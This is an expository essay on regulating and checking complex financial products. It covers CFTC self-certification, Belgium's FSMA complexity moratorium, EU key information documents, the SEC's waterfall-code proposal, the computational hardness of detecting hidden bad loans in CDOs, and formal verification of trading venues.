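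### From approval to self-certification in US futures

From 1974 to 2000, US exchanges needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) before they could list a new futures contract. The House of Representatives had wanted an explicit economic-purpose test. Industry objected that nobody could predict how people would use a new product, and Congress settled on a vaguer requirement that the contract not be "contrary to the public interest". The CFTC interpreted that phrase as including an economic-purpose test.

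According to Omarova, an exchange had to show in its filing that commercial users of the commodity could reasonably be expected to use the contract for pricing or hedging more than occasionally. It also had to justify the detailed terms, such as where sellers could deliver the goods and how the price would vary with quality, and explain any departure from normal practice in the trade. The CFTC also checked whether the exchange could police trading in the contract. From 1983, the CFTC generally had up to a year to decide.

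The CFTC had few new contracts to review compared with the number a search program could generate. In December 1997 its chair, Brooksley Born, said that exchanges had submitted 15 since the spring. The agency could also challenge existing contracts. In December 1996 it told the Chicago Board of Trade that the delivery terms of its corn and soybean futures no longer gave enough protection against manipulation, and the exchange eventually changed them. Omarova nevertheless finds it hard to tell how rigorous the screening was, because a few powerful exchanges dominated the industry and worked closely with their regulator.

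The exchanges complained that waiting for approval lost them business to foreign rivals and to private derivatives deals. In 1997 the CFTC introduced a ten-day fast track for some contracts and a 45-day limit for most others. The exchanges wanted the rules loosened further, and in November 1999 the CFTC allowed them to certify contracts themselves and list them without approval. Congress put this into law in December 2000. An exchange now declares in writing that a contract complies with the law, and may also ask for the CFTC's approval. The law still requires that contracts not be easy to manipulate, and in 2011 the CFTC prohibited contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and illegal activity.

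In January 2025 the exchange Kalshi used self-certification to list sports event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a specified result occurs. Gambling regulators in Nevada and New Jersey ordered it to stop offering them in those states. Kalshi sued, arguing that under federal law only the CFTC could regulate its contracts. Under the pre-2000 test, Kalshi would have had to show before listing the contracts that businesses would regularly use them for hedging or pricing. Under self-certification, the public was already trading them while it was still disputed whether they were financial products or bets.

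Few products are easier to understand than a contract that pays a dollar if a particular team wins. The dispute is about whether such contracts serve a purpose, which a rule requiring products to be understood would not address. Weyl and Posner anticipated this problem in 2012. They thought there might be a strong case for contracts on politics or international affairs, whose prices could help people plan, but not for contracts on the lives of celebrities.

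### Belgium's screen for complexity

Belgium has a narrower scheme that is still running. Since 1 August 2011, its Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA) has asked banks and other distributors to sign a voluntary moratorium on selling "particularly complex" structured products to retail investors. The FSMA said the moratorium would remain in force until new rules replaced it. According to the FSMA's *What products are affected?*, it applies to structured products sold as notes, funds, insurance contracts or deposits.

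The detailed rules are in the FSMA's *Technical questions relating to the provisions of the moratorium* (2011), which the regulator has updated many times. A distributor sends in its marketing materials, and the FSMA replies within five working days of receiving a complete file. Distributors may exempt clients who hold at least €500,000 with one institution, but only for the money above that amount. The documents for such a sale must state at the top of the first page that the FSMA considers the product particularly complex.

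At the launch, the trade publication SRP summarised the criteria as an accessible underlying asset, a strategy that is not too complex, a payoff with no more than three mechanisms, and transparency about costs, credit risk and market value. The example note would not meet these criteria, but its maker could fix some of the problems without making the note any easier to judge.

The underlying, which determines the product's return, must be accessible, meaning that retail investors can follow it. An interest rate qualifies if they can look it up on a free website and in the press. A published share index must have existed for at least a year, have a single clear objective, be diversified and change its composition no more than once a quarter. Its price, method and contents must be public, and unrelated firms must also use it. The maker can instead use a fixed selection of shares or a customised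 index built for the product, but either must contain at least 16 shares. The example note fails because it has only three shares.

Suppose the maker raises the number to 16. Since the weights change every month, the note now depends on a customised index. The rules for choosing and weighting the index's shares must be objective and settled by the time of sale, and the index manager may not use discretion. The FSMA's guidance does not mention trained models. A model frozen before the sale arguably meets these requirements, because the same prices always produce the same weights, whereas a model that the maker keeps retraining would not. But nobody has to be able to explain the frozen model. The maker must publish the index's composition at least quarterly, so holders might see only one monthly reset in three.

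To judge a product's strategy, the FSMA compares the most an investor can gain with the most they can lose. The example note can pay 45% in interest over five years and lose all of the capital. Even after counting the interest, the worst result is a 55% loss, which is more than the 45% gain, so the note fails.

A tiny change in the underlying asset must not alter what the investor receives by more than 10% of the amount invested. The FSMA illustrates this with a five-year note that pays 5% a year, but only 1% if the underlying asset falls below its starting value. The slightest fall below that value could cost the holder four percentage points a year, or 20% of the investment over five years. The example note has a similar jump at 60% of a share's starting value. If one share finishes exactly at that level, the holder loses nothing, but if it closes a cent lower on the last day, the holder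 loses about 40% on that share. With three equally weighted shares, this is 13.3% of the investment, which breaks the rule. With 16, it would be 2.5%, which is acceptable.

The seller also could not call the 60% condition capital protection, because the FSMA reserves that term for unconditional protection of at least 90% of the capital. The note satisfies the rule against teasers, which are fixed returns that stop partway through, because the 9% continues for all five years. The note also could not be subordinated, which would rank the holder behind other creditors if the issuer failed.

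**Number of mechanisms.** A payoff formula may contain no more than three mechanisms. The FSMA leaves out some that it considers helpful to the client:

- a guaranteed minimum payment
- a feature that locks in past gains as a minimum
- certain ways of averaging prices or choosing a favourable starting or closing price
- a payment based on the size of a price move in either direction

The FSMA counts multipliers, "best of" features and coupons that make up for missed payments as mechanisms. For a customised index, it also counts the mechanisms in the index calculation, including sums, averages, caps and measures of volatility, and again allows no more than three.

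In the example note, the fixed 9% does not count, while the 60% condition and the weighted average probably count as one each. If the trained model also counts as one mechanism, the total is three and the note passes, but the total could run to thousands if every multiplication and addition inside the model counts. The FSMA designed the count for formulas that people write, and its guidance does not settle how to count the mechanisms in a formula that a machine has learned.

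**Transparency.** The marketing materials must give all the costs, including the gap between the price and the value of what the buyer gets. They must also identify the main parties whose failure could cost the buyer money. The maker of the example note could formally meet these requirements, but any figure for the note's cost would depend on an assumption about how the model will set the weights.

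### What the screening has achieved

The following counts of structured products with new features come from SRP's reports on the FSMA's annual reports. The 2019 figures are from an SRP report, those for 2020 are from *FSMA bans 12 structured products, detects KID shortcomings*, and those for the last two years are from *FSMA bans five products, targets crypto investments*.

| Year | Examined | Refused | Share refused |
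|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| 2020 | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| 2021 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 2022 | 16 | 5 | 31% |

Trade reports give either 16 or 20 refusals for 2018. In 2023 the FSMA refused none, because the products were less complex than before, according to SRP. Makers may have learned what the regulator will accept. Higher interest rates may also have contributed, since they make it cheaper to offer a decent return without elaborate conditions.

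The scheme has not stopped Belgians from buying structured products. SRP's *Belgium Q4 2025 record volumes driven by fixed income galore* reports sales of €2.3 billion from 35 products in the last quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2014, sales were €2.7 billion from 112 products, so the average product is now much larger. This would be good for buyers if it means they are choosing among fewer and simpler designs. But neither the sales figures nor the refusals show whether buyers earned more. A fair test would compare the returns on Belgian products, after costs, with those on similar products sold over the same years in a country without the moratorium.

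Industry reactions were mixed. GlobalCapital's *Belgian Moratorium On Complex Structured Products* reported that observers thought payouts might become clearer but market and credit risk would remain. Speakers at a derivatives conference complained that the moratorium had hurt competition, according to GlobalCapital's *SFOA*. The Belgian legal scholar Gaëtane Schaeken Willemaers (2014), in *Client protection under Belgian financial law*, regards product bans as a last resort and prefers rules on how firms design and sell products. Her article is a legal assessment and does not measure what happened to buyers.

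### Could a search program satisfy the rules?

People have already found ways to add complexity that the criteria did not cover. In November 2011, less than four months after the moratorium began, the FSMA clarified that the limit on mechanisms also applied to those inside customised indices. In 2014 it excluded subordinated structured products, a combination it had not encountered when it wrote the rules. The products it refused from 2020 to 2022 were mostly linked to issuers' own indices. In October 2023 it added that firms should aim products with complex underlying assets, including customised indices, only at investors with a high level of financial knowledge. By the regulator's account, a product can therefore satisfy the moratorium and still be too hard for most retail investors to judge.

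A program could explore the permitted designs much faster. Suppose it has a catalogue of 20 mechanisms, each with ten possible settings, and each note combines three of them. There are 1,140 ways to choose the mechanisms and 1.14 million possible notes once the settings are included. The program could discard every note that breaks a rule and rank the rest by the issuer's margin. Many of the top-ranked notes might be harmless, but the ranking would favour notes that buyers tend to overvalue.

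Such a note can be simple. One could return all the capital after five years and add half of the gain on whichever of 16 named shares has done worst, with no bonus if that share has fallen. The guaranteed repayment does not count as a mechanism, so the only two are choosing the worst share and halving its gain. The payoff has no sudden jump, and the buyer cannot lose capital under the formula. The note therefore appears to pass the published criteria.

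The buyer receives a bonus only if all 16 shares rise. If each has a 60% chance of rising and they move independently, the chance of a bonus is 0.6¹⁶, or about 1 in 3,500. If they always rise and fall together, the chance is 60%. As with the two-bond CDO, the result depends almost entirely on the correlation. The cost disclosure might alert a careful buyer, but the maker would calculate the cost using its own estimate of the correlation. To catch the problem, an FSMA reviewer would have to question that estimate within five working days, and counting the product's mechanisms would give the reviewer no reason to do so.

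## Disclosing how a product works

Under a disclosure rule, the maker publishes certain facts about a product and buyers decide for themselves. No official has to examine the product, so the rule works for any number of new designs, including everything a search program produces. The rule protects buyers only if someone reads the facts and can work out what they imply.

Retail investors get a standard document of a few pages. Professional investors have the prospectus, which contains all the terms and may run to hundreds of pages. Analysts who value mortgage securities also want material that a computer can process, such as data on every loan or a program that calculates each payment.

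### A short document for the public

In the European Union (EU), firms must give retail investors a key information document before selling them a structured product. The document can be no longer than three pages and explains what the product is, what it costs, what the buyer might get back and what happens if the issuer cannot pay. It also gives a risk score from 1 to 7, so that buyers can compare very different products.

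The score for a structured product comes from a simulation. Under technical rules that the EU adopted in 2017, the maker generates at least 10,000 possible futures by drawing daily price movements at random from recent years, and calculates what the product would pay in each. The maker then finds the result that only 2.5% of the futures fall below, discounts it to today's money and converts it into a yearly volatility:

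volatility = (√(3.842 − 2 ln V) − 1.96) / √T

V is that poor result as a fraction of the amount invested, and T is the number of years. A volatility below 0.5% puts the product in class 1 for market risk, 5% to 12% puts it in class 3, and 80% or more puts it in class 7. A weak issuer can raise the final score.

The example note's score depends on the model that resets the weights. On the earlier assumptions, if the model always moves the weight away from shares that have closed below 60%, the holder loses capital only 0.8% of the time. Because this is less than 2.5%, the poor result contains no loss. V is then above 1, so the formula gives a volatility below zero and the note is in class 1. If the model instead moves the weight towards falling shares, V might be 0.7 even after counting the interest, which gives a volatility of 7.8% and puts the note in class 3. The contract is the same in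 both cases, and the buyer sees only the score.

The simulation could also misrepresent how the model behaves. Because it draws days at random, its prices have no lasting trends, so a model that had learned to follow trends in real markets might choose quite different weights in the simulation. The document would still state the 9% interest and the 60% condition, but it would have room for little more about the weights than the fact that a model adjusts them each month.

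The rules for these documents are unsettled. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted on a modernised key information document and on wider investor-protection rules, according to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) from EPRS, the Parliament's research service. Parliament rejected the protection rules, although approval had looked like a formality. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reports that members objected to too much bureaucracy and too little protection. The negotiated text would add a "Product at a glance" section, according to *EU Retail Investment Strategy* by the law firm Linklaters, and would require the documents to be machine-readable, according to another law firm, CMS. Most of the changes were not due to apply until about 2029, so firms still use the existing document.

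The United Kingdom is replacing its version of the document with a more flexible "product summary". According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), makers have been able to use either document since 6 April 2026, and the new rules take full effect on 8 June 2027. The FCA standardises how firms calculate costs, risk and past performance but leaves them considerable freedom over design. CMS lists structured products among those covered, so the example note would need a summary if its maker sold it to the British public. The maker could use that freedom to explain the weighting model, but the required content is mainly about costs, risk and returns.

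### What buyers got from complicated formulas

The more buyers lose when they misjudge a payoff formula, the more a short document needs to achieve. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) examines about 55,000 structured products that banks and other firms sold to households in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, before the key information document existed. A commercial database described each product's payoff formula in English and in a consistent style. The researchers wrote a program that used these descriptions to count the features in each formula, such as a cap on gains, and the possible scenarios, which it identified by words such as "if" and "otherwise". The program also measured the length of each description.

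Two of their examples show how the count works. Unigarant, a German product from 2002, returned the buyer's capital plus half of any rise in the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies. It had one feature and one scenario, and its description took 226 characters. Fixeo, which Crédit Agricole sold in France in 2010, followed the same index for up to three years. If the index was at or above its starting level after 18 months, the product ended and paid 112% of the investment. Otherwise it ran to the end of the third year and paid 124% if the index had recovered, 100% if it was down by no more than 40%, and 100% minus the whole fall if it was down by more. Fixeo had three features and four scenarios, and its description took 636 characters.

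The average product had 2.5 features, and complexity rose by more than 15% over the period. Banks advertised these products by their headline rate, the yearly return in the best case, and sometimes put it in the product's name. The headline rate averaged 8.2%, while the five-year market interest rate averaged 3.7%. Each additional feature was associated with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher, after the researchers controlled for the seller, country, year and type of product. More complex products were also more likely to expose the buyer to a complete loss.

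To estimate the banks' profit, Célérier and Vallée priced 141 products linked to the Euro Stoxx 50 and compared each price with what the bank would have paid to hedge its obligations. The hidden markup averaged 0.76% a year, or about 3.8% over five years, and each extra feature added 0.34 percentage points a year to the markup. The fees that banks disclosed were not significantly related to complexity, so a buyer who compared only those fees would have missed the extra cost. The researchers suggest that a 2007 EU requirement to disclose fees may have encouraged banks to take more of their profit through the formula. The current key information document must count the markup as a cost, so buyers can now see it if the maker estimates the product's value honestly.

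Buyers of complex products also did worse afterwards. Products with a single payment at the end returned an average of 2% a year before disclosed fees, 1.7 percentage points less than a risk-free investment of the same length. Share prices collapsed during this period, so a low average is unsurprising. The comparison between products is more informative because the researchers adjusted for when each was sold and how long it ran. An extra feature was associated with a return 0.40 percentage points lower according to their results table, or 0.58 points lower according to their text.

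Célérier and Vallée think banks used complex products to cater to people who wanted a high headline rate. They doubt the more favourable explanation, that banks were tailoring risks to what different households want. Savings banks, whose customers are mostly rural or on low to middle incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did, so that explanation would require those customers to have unusually elaborate preferences about risk. The data show correlations and cannot establish what the banks intended, and the profit estimates are based on a small share of the products. Still, headline rates, markups and later returns are all consistent with the researchers' explanation.

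A reader would learn little about the example note from their count of features, as with the FSMA's count of mechanisms. The program looked for wording that matched a fixed list, so the weighting model would add at most one feature to the count, however much it affected the holder's losses.

A shorter document does not necessarily lead to better choices. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2009) gave some participants full fund prospectuses and others the short summary introduced by the SEC. People with the summary decided faster but chose no better. Participants did not avoid funds with an upfront sales charge, even when they would hold the fund for only a month and the charge would outweigh almost any difference in returns. The experiment tested choices, not comprehension, but it used ordinary funds, which are much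 simpler than the example note.

### Prospectuses and data on every loan

Professional investors have more time and training, but the evidence on how they used disclosure before 2008 is mixed. When it reformed disclosure for securities backed by loans, the SEC (2014) cited research by Manuel Adelino suggesting that buyers of triple-A mortgage tranches knew less about the loans than buyers of riskier tranches and relied more on ratings. It also cited Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan, who found that investors allowed for the more generous ratings that large issuers received.

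William Irving, a portfolio manager at Fidelity, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2009 that it was hard to insist on better disclosure or simpler products because demand was so high that investors had to compete with each other. Investors also complained that they had too little time to read the disclosures. The 2014 rule gives them a preliminary prospectus at least three business days before the first sale when an issuer uses the SEC's fast-track registration. Three days is still little time to study a deal backed by thousands of mortgages, so many investors need data that software can process.

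The same rule therefore requires issuers of registered securities to publish standardised data on each loan in the pool. For home mortgages, this means hundreds of data points per loan, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Since the SEC adopted the rule, nobody has issued a registered "private-label" (not government-backed) security backed by home mortgages. Issuers have instead used government-backed deals, or unregistered ones they may sell only to large institutions. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda, quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Seeks Feedback on Expanding Access to RMBS Markets*, concludes that the current approach "does not work". In a consultation paper, the SEC (2025) reopened the question of how much loan data to require.

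The absence of registered deals shows that issuers avoided the rule, but not how useful the data would have been to investors. The market for these securities had almost disappeared before 2014, and government guarantees supported most mortgage lending. Issuers could also easily avoid the disclosure by leaving deals unregistered. The SEC had proposed in 2010 to require the same disclosure for unregistered deals, but it omitted that requirement from the final rule.

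The European Central Bank had more power to demand disclosure. From January 2013, banks that wanted to borrow from it against securities backed by loans had to report on each loan in a standard format. Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2017) found in *Enhancing Loan Quality Through Transparency* that securitised loans made under this regime defaulted less often and caused smaller losses when they did default. Banks apparently lent more carefully once outsiders could check the loans. This suggests that detailed disclosure can help even when most investors never analyse the data, because the product's maker knows that someone might.

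For the example note, the closest equivalent to loan data would be a record of every monthly weight, which would let an analyst see whether the model had tended to favour falling shares. The prospectus would add the exact contract terms, the issuer's conflicts of interest and presumably a general description of how the model works. An analyst could not tell from either document what weights the model would choose in conditions new to it.

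### The SEC's plan to publish a program

The SEC's proposal (2010) would have required issuers to file loan data and a computer program of each deal's payment rules. Bankers call these rules the waterfall, because cash reaches the senior tranche first and flows down to the others. The program would have been filed as source code in Python, a common programming language, and anyone could have downloaded it. An investor would have loaded the loan data, entered assumptions about interest rates, defaults and early repayments, and seen what each tranche would receive.

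The core of a waterfall can be simple. One prospectus clause says that repaid principal goes to five classes of notes in order, until each class has got all its money back. In a program this becomes a calculation for each class in turn:

payment = the smaller of (what the class is still owed) and (the cash left after the classes ahead of it)

If $100 million comes in and the top class is owed $70 million, it gets all $70 million and the next class gets up to $30 million. A person can follow the clause without the program, but the program can repeat the calculation for every month of a 30-year deal, under thousands of different assumptions.

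Jordan Johnson (2010), a computer science teacher, welcomed using code to state contract terms unambiguously but urged the SEC not to insist on Python, which was not designed for contracts. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *Taking the Plunge* (2010), warned of great difficulty and cost, and of legal liability. Issuers and the American Bar Association also objected. The SEC left the program requirement out when it revised its proposals in August 2011, saying it planned to propose it again. The 2014 final rule lists the requirement among the proposals that the SEC was not adopting "at this time" and that "remain outstanding".

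The fullest case against the plan is *The SEC's Waterfall Software Development Proposal* (Bubb, 2015). Ryan Bubb, a law professor, wrote it as a paid consultant to Intex Solutions, which sells the software that most of the industry used to model mortgage securities. He argues that issuers did not need to write programs for investors, who could already license them from Intex or its competitors. These companies had all the information they needed to write the programs, because the prospectus set out the payment rules in full. Bubb also rejects the SEC's estimate that each program would take two hours of work once an issuer had set up its systems.

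Intex had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Bubb's evidence from the crisis is hard to dismiss. Issuers had the software and still lost heavily on the securities they kept. Citigroup held about $41 billion of mortgage securities in 2007 and had lost $42.9 billion on mortgage-related assets by May 2008. In 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers could calculate the effects of a fall in house prices well enough, but they did not expect one. They calculated that losses on a pool of subprime mortgages would reach 17.1% if prices fell by 5% for three years. They gave this scenario a probability of 5%, and it was the only one they considered in which prices fell. The actual fall was worse than the one in their scenario.

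Publishing the code would therefore probably not have prevented the crisis. It might still have helped investors who could not afford the commercial software, or outside researchers who wanted to test the rating agencies' assumptions. The objection about cost has also weakened, because language models can now turn much of a contract into code. Someone still has to check that the code matches the contract.

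### Can a description be accurate and still be understood?

Two years after the SEC's proposal, Henry Hu, a law professor at the University of Texas, published *Too Complex to Depict?*. He argues that securities law relies on an intermediary, such as the issuer, to observe reality and describe it to investors. In his summary, *Innovation, “Pure Information,” and the SEC Disclosure Paradigm* (2012), he says that modern finance undermines this arrangement in two ways. Some products and banks are too complex for words, accounts, charts or risk measures to capture, so investors get little more than "shadowy, gross outlines". The intermediary may also fail to understand what it is describing, or may act as if it did not. Hu illustrates both problems with JPMorgan, which lost heavily on derivatives in 2012.

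His remedy is to add what he calls pure information. Issuers could let investors download the underlying facts directly, free of the issuer's mistakes and bias. Investors would then lose the benefit of the issuer's analysis, so Hu wants regulators to use both approaches and mixtures of the two. He also considers simplifying some large banks themselves, and asks whether a bank that is too complex to depict may be "too complex to exist". Applying that question to products leads back to a legibility rule, because the regulator would keep a product off the market if disclosure failed.

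Schwarcz had earlier described a similar dilemma in *Rethinking the Disclosure Paradigm in a World of Complexity*. A description of a very complex deal either oversimplifies it or contains more detail than most investors can follow. Gerding objects in *Can Technology Solve Information Overload and Complexity in Securities Disclosure?* (2017) that Hu and Schwarcz play down how often issuers create the complexity deliberately, sometimes to mislead investors or get around capital rules. If so, better disclosure technology would help less, because an issuer could respond by making the product even more complicated.

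Mortgage waterfalls are weak support for Hu's argument, because lawyers had already written down their long, tedious payment rules exactly, and programmers could convert them into code. A trained model fits his description much better. Saying that the example note's model "responds to recent prices and volatility" would be accurate but almost useless. Publishing every number in the network would be complete, but a person who read them all would learn very little.

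A program that investors can run partly avoids this choice, because they can learn what the model does without reading it. Someone with the note's full model could feed it thousands of possible price histories and record the weights it chose. If the model usually moved towards falling shares, they would soon see this and could replace a guess with the expected loss of $244. By Brunnermeier's definition, anyone with the exact program understands which weights the model will choose for a particular set of prices.

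Bubb's main objection also doesn't apply to trained neural networks. Software companies could reproduce a mortgage waterfall because the prospectus contained all the rules, but nobody could rebuild a trained neural network from a paragraph describing it. Investors can therefore test the model only if the issuer provides it.

The investor would still have to choose the price histories, as Lehman's analysts chose their house-price scenarios, and could leave out the one that matters. Running the model shows which weights it outputs but not why, so the results may be a poor guide to conditions unlike those tested. Computational limits may also prevent investors from finding a flaw that the maker has hidden.

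Publication could also cost the holders money. Other traders could run the model before each monthly reset, predict which shares the issuer would have to buy or sell to hedge the note, and trade first. The issuer would probably pass the expected cost on to buyers through worse terms. Publishing the model after a delay would reduce the problem, but if the issuer had retrained it in the meantime, investors would be testing an old version. Even if the issuer published each new model immediately, existing holders could respond only by selling the note at whatever price the issuer or another buyer would offer.

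## Limits on checking a product by computation

A buyer may be unable to value a product even if the seller publishes everything that determines what it pays, and even if the buyer has plenty of time and the fastest computers available. This is because some problems are easy to set but very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding those two factors from the answer takes much longer. If the number has 1,000 digits, no existing computer could find its factors in any plausible time.

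In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge (2012) describe a contract that includes a 1,000-digit number. It pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller chose the factors and can estimate what the contract is worth, but a buyer who doesn't know them can read every term and still have no idea what to pay. Nobody sells contracts like this, but the researchers argue that the same gap between what sellers and buyers know can arise in products built much like ordinary CDOs.

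### Hiding bad loans in a family of products

An example with invented numbers illustrates their model. A bank has made 400,000 loans, in 40,000 classes of ten similar loans each. Most loans repay $1,000 with probability one half and otherwise pay nothing. In 400 classes, which economists would call lemons, no loan ever repays. Buyers know there may be up to 400 lemon classes, but only the bank knows which they are. The bank builds 1,000 products, each from 400 loans in different classes. A product pays $170,000 if no more than 230 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise.

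If the bank assigns the loans at random, each product gets about four lemons. The expected number of defaults per product is 202, with a standard deviation of about 10, so only two or three of the 1,000 products fail. If the bank instead puts 120 lemons into each of 33 products, it uses nearly all of them. The expected number of defaults in each of these products is then 260, with 120 from the lemons and 140 from the other 280 loans, so each is almost certain to fail. Arora and colleagues call such a group of products a booby trap.

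Someone who owned all the loans outright would lose $2 million in expected repayments because of the lemons. The table shows the equivalent loss for the products' buyers. The second row assumes that a product with more than 230 defaults still pays whatever its remaining loans bring in, as the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO would.

| Type of product | Loans assigned at random | Lemons concentrated in 33 products |
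|---|---|---|
| Pays all or nothing | $0.2 million | $5.6 million |
| Passes on losses gradually | about $4,000 | $1 million |

With random assignment, buyers are much better off than if they owned the loans directly, which is the usual economic argument for CDOs. With the trap, buyers of the all-or-nothing product lose more than the lemons cost, because a failed product pays nothing even though about 140 of its loans repay. The gradual version limits these losses. In the paper's analysis, losses are greatest for an all-or-nothing CDO-squared, where a trap can eliminate nearly the whole payout.

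To look for a trap, a buyer can draw the disclosed pools as a graph, with one row of dots for the products, another for the classes, and a line from each product to every class it contains. A trap is a set of products and a set of classes with far more lines between them than chance would produce, which is called a dense subgraph. With unlimited computing power, the buyer could find the trap without knowing which loans were bad by examining every possible set of 400 classes, but there are about 10⁹⁷¹ such sets.

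The theorem relies on the *densest subgraph assumption*, which concerns two ways a bank can link products to classes. In the paper's notation, there are N classes and M products, each containing D loans. An honest bank links every product to D classes at random. A dishonest bank picks m of the products and a set of 2n classes, draws d of each chosen product's links from that set, and makes the remaining links at random. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can distinguish the two resulting graphs appreciably better than guessing. It applies only if the dishonest bank's concentration of links is inconspicuous, which requires, among other conditions, that (md²/n)² be much smaller than MD²/N.

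Given the assumption, Arora and colleagues prove that buyers limited to such algorithms can't rule out a trap. For all-or-nothing products, the extra loss is at least proportional to n√(N/M), and it is more than the lemons would cost someone who owned the loans.

A buyer could catch the invented bank, because with m = 33, d = 120 and n = 200, (md²/n)² is about 5.6 million, while MD²/N is only 4,000. Comparing the products two at a time would be enough, since two trapped products would share about 38 classes and two ordinary ones about four. The theorem describes what happens as the numbers grow, when a bank can spread its lemons over so many classes that no pair of products looks odd. It doesn't give the size at which checking a real family of products would become hopeless.

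Honest sellers lose money too, because there is no known simple way to prove that a trap is absent, so buyers have to assume the worst. Arora and colleagues give the example of a bank that needs cash and so values a dollar of loans at 90 cents. Compared with what the loans would be worth without lemons, the bank loses 2.3% if it sells many products to buyers who can check them, and 8.5% if the buyers can't. It would lose 6.2% by selling the loans directly and 9% by selling nothing.

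### How far the result applies

The result requires a seller who knows which assets are bad and is willing to exploit that knowledge, and a large family of products whose payoffs depend on whether a total crosses a threshold. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates the danger with 1,000 CDOs. A reader objected that a problem can be hard in general and still be solvable at the sizes used in practice. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, agreed that they had not studied real derivatives thoroughly, but he expected real-world complications to make checking harder. He added that practitioners relied on simulation rather than the best available search algorithms, so they might miss even a trap that those algorithms could find.

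Arora and colleagues also discuss two ways to prevent tampering. The bank could assign loans using random numbers from a trusted public authority, although this is harder when the pools also have to meet other requirements. Alternatively, the payoff could depend on a formula other than a simple count of defaults. In a pool of D loans, about √D lemons are enough to shift the count noticeably. If the payoff changed only with a much larger number of lemons, the bank would have to concentrate them so densely in certain pools that known algorithms could find the pattern. Arora and colleagues leave the details of such formulas to later work, and buyers might find them harder to understand than a count of defaults.

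The example note depends on three shares, too few to hide a dense subgraph. The result is more relevant to an issuer whose search program assembles thousands of products from a common pool of assets. If the program had forecasts of which assets would do badly and scored its designs by the issuer's margin, it could learn to concentrate those assets in some of the products without any employee planning it.

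### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a better-known assumption about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the logical conditions in a list, each involving up to three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the running time of the algorithm that refutes ETH grows roughly like exp(n/√log n).

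This does not refute the densest subgraph assumption. Arora and colleagues assume it directly rather than deriving it from ETH, and it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The new running time is shorter than ETH allowed but still grows much faster than any fixed power of n. The algorithm also has no practical use for a buyer. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

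The refutation does weaken the case that dense subgraphs are hard to find. Computer scientists had used ETH to argue that they are hard even to approximate in the worst case, and those arguments have lost their premise. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with a shorter version of the paper, had warned that the densest subgraph assumption was less standard than the belief that P and NP differ, and that it might be false. The assumption remains unproved and unrefuted, so it is better treated as a statement about today's algorithms than as a permanent limit on what buyers can check.

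### Proving one property of a trading system

Through formal verification, a computer can sometimes prove something about a program that no person could follow from beginning to end. *Creating Safe and Fair Markets* (Ignatovich and Passmore, 2015) explains this with a program that sorts lists of numbers. Tests can cover only some of the infinitely many possible lists, but a proof can cover all of them. It does this by showing that the program sorts the simplest list correctly and that, if it sorts any given list correctly, it also sorts that list correctly with one more number added. If the program has a fault, the verification software can look for a counterexample, a specific input that makes the program fail.

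Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore had a commercial interest in verification, because they founded Aesthetic Integration, which makes the verification program Imandra. Their most detailed example is a dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display its orders. In January 2015, UBS agreed to pay more than $14.4 million to settle charges about its dark pool. According to the SEC (2015), UBS had failed to tell all its subscribers about an order type that it pitched almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders.

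For *Case Study* (2015), Ignatovich and Passmore turned UBS's public description of the pool into about 800 lines of code. They then wrote down four properties to check:

- the pool never accepts prices in fractions smaller than the legal minimum
- only the restrictions that UBS has disclosed can stop two matching orders from trading
- the ranking of orders is consistent, so that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C
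- an order with at least as good a price trades first, other things being equal

Imandra found in less than two seconds that the ranking was inconsistent. Its counterexample used three orders at the same price. The first was a firm order and the other two were conditional, meaning the trader had only signalled interest. The first order outranked the second because firm orders came before conditional ones that arrived at the same time. The second outranked the third because it was larger. But the first did not outrank the third, which had arrived earlier. An employee could find each of these rules reasonable without noticing that together they could not produce a consistent ranking.

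Imandra also found a counterexample to the last property, but the cause was a setting that clients could choose. A failed check may therefore mean that the property is too strict. Ignatovich and Passmore had access only to the public description, which they found ambiguous, so they could not say whether the live system had the ranking fault. To remedy this, Aesthetic Integration (2015) proposed in a letter to the SEC that trading venues file their rules in a language that a computer can analyse and regularly compare the live system's behaviour with the filing. The SEC had once wanted issuers to file payment rules as code in much the same way.

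Researchers outside the company work on similar problems. Sarswat and Singh's *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) presents a framework for checking the auctions that exchanges use to match buyers with sellers. Kerber's *Using formal verification to develop higher assurance, more maintainable financial software* lists Bridgewater and Goldman Sachs among the firms applying such methods. Passmore's *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (2024) includes trading algorithms as well as venues among the systems to verify.

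For trading algorithms, the easiest properties to state are limits on orders. Ignatovich and Passmore give the examples of never exceeding a trader's limit or a maximum order size, and never selling short a stock on which short sales are restricted. The owner of the example strategy could add a few lines of ordinary code that cap any order from the neural network at 50 contracts. A proof about those lines would still hold after the weekly retraining, because it wouldn't depend on what the network had learned. A claim about the network's own decisions, such as that it never sells faster as prices fall, would need a new proof after each retraining.

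### Checking compared with understanding

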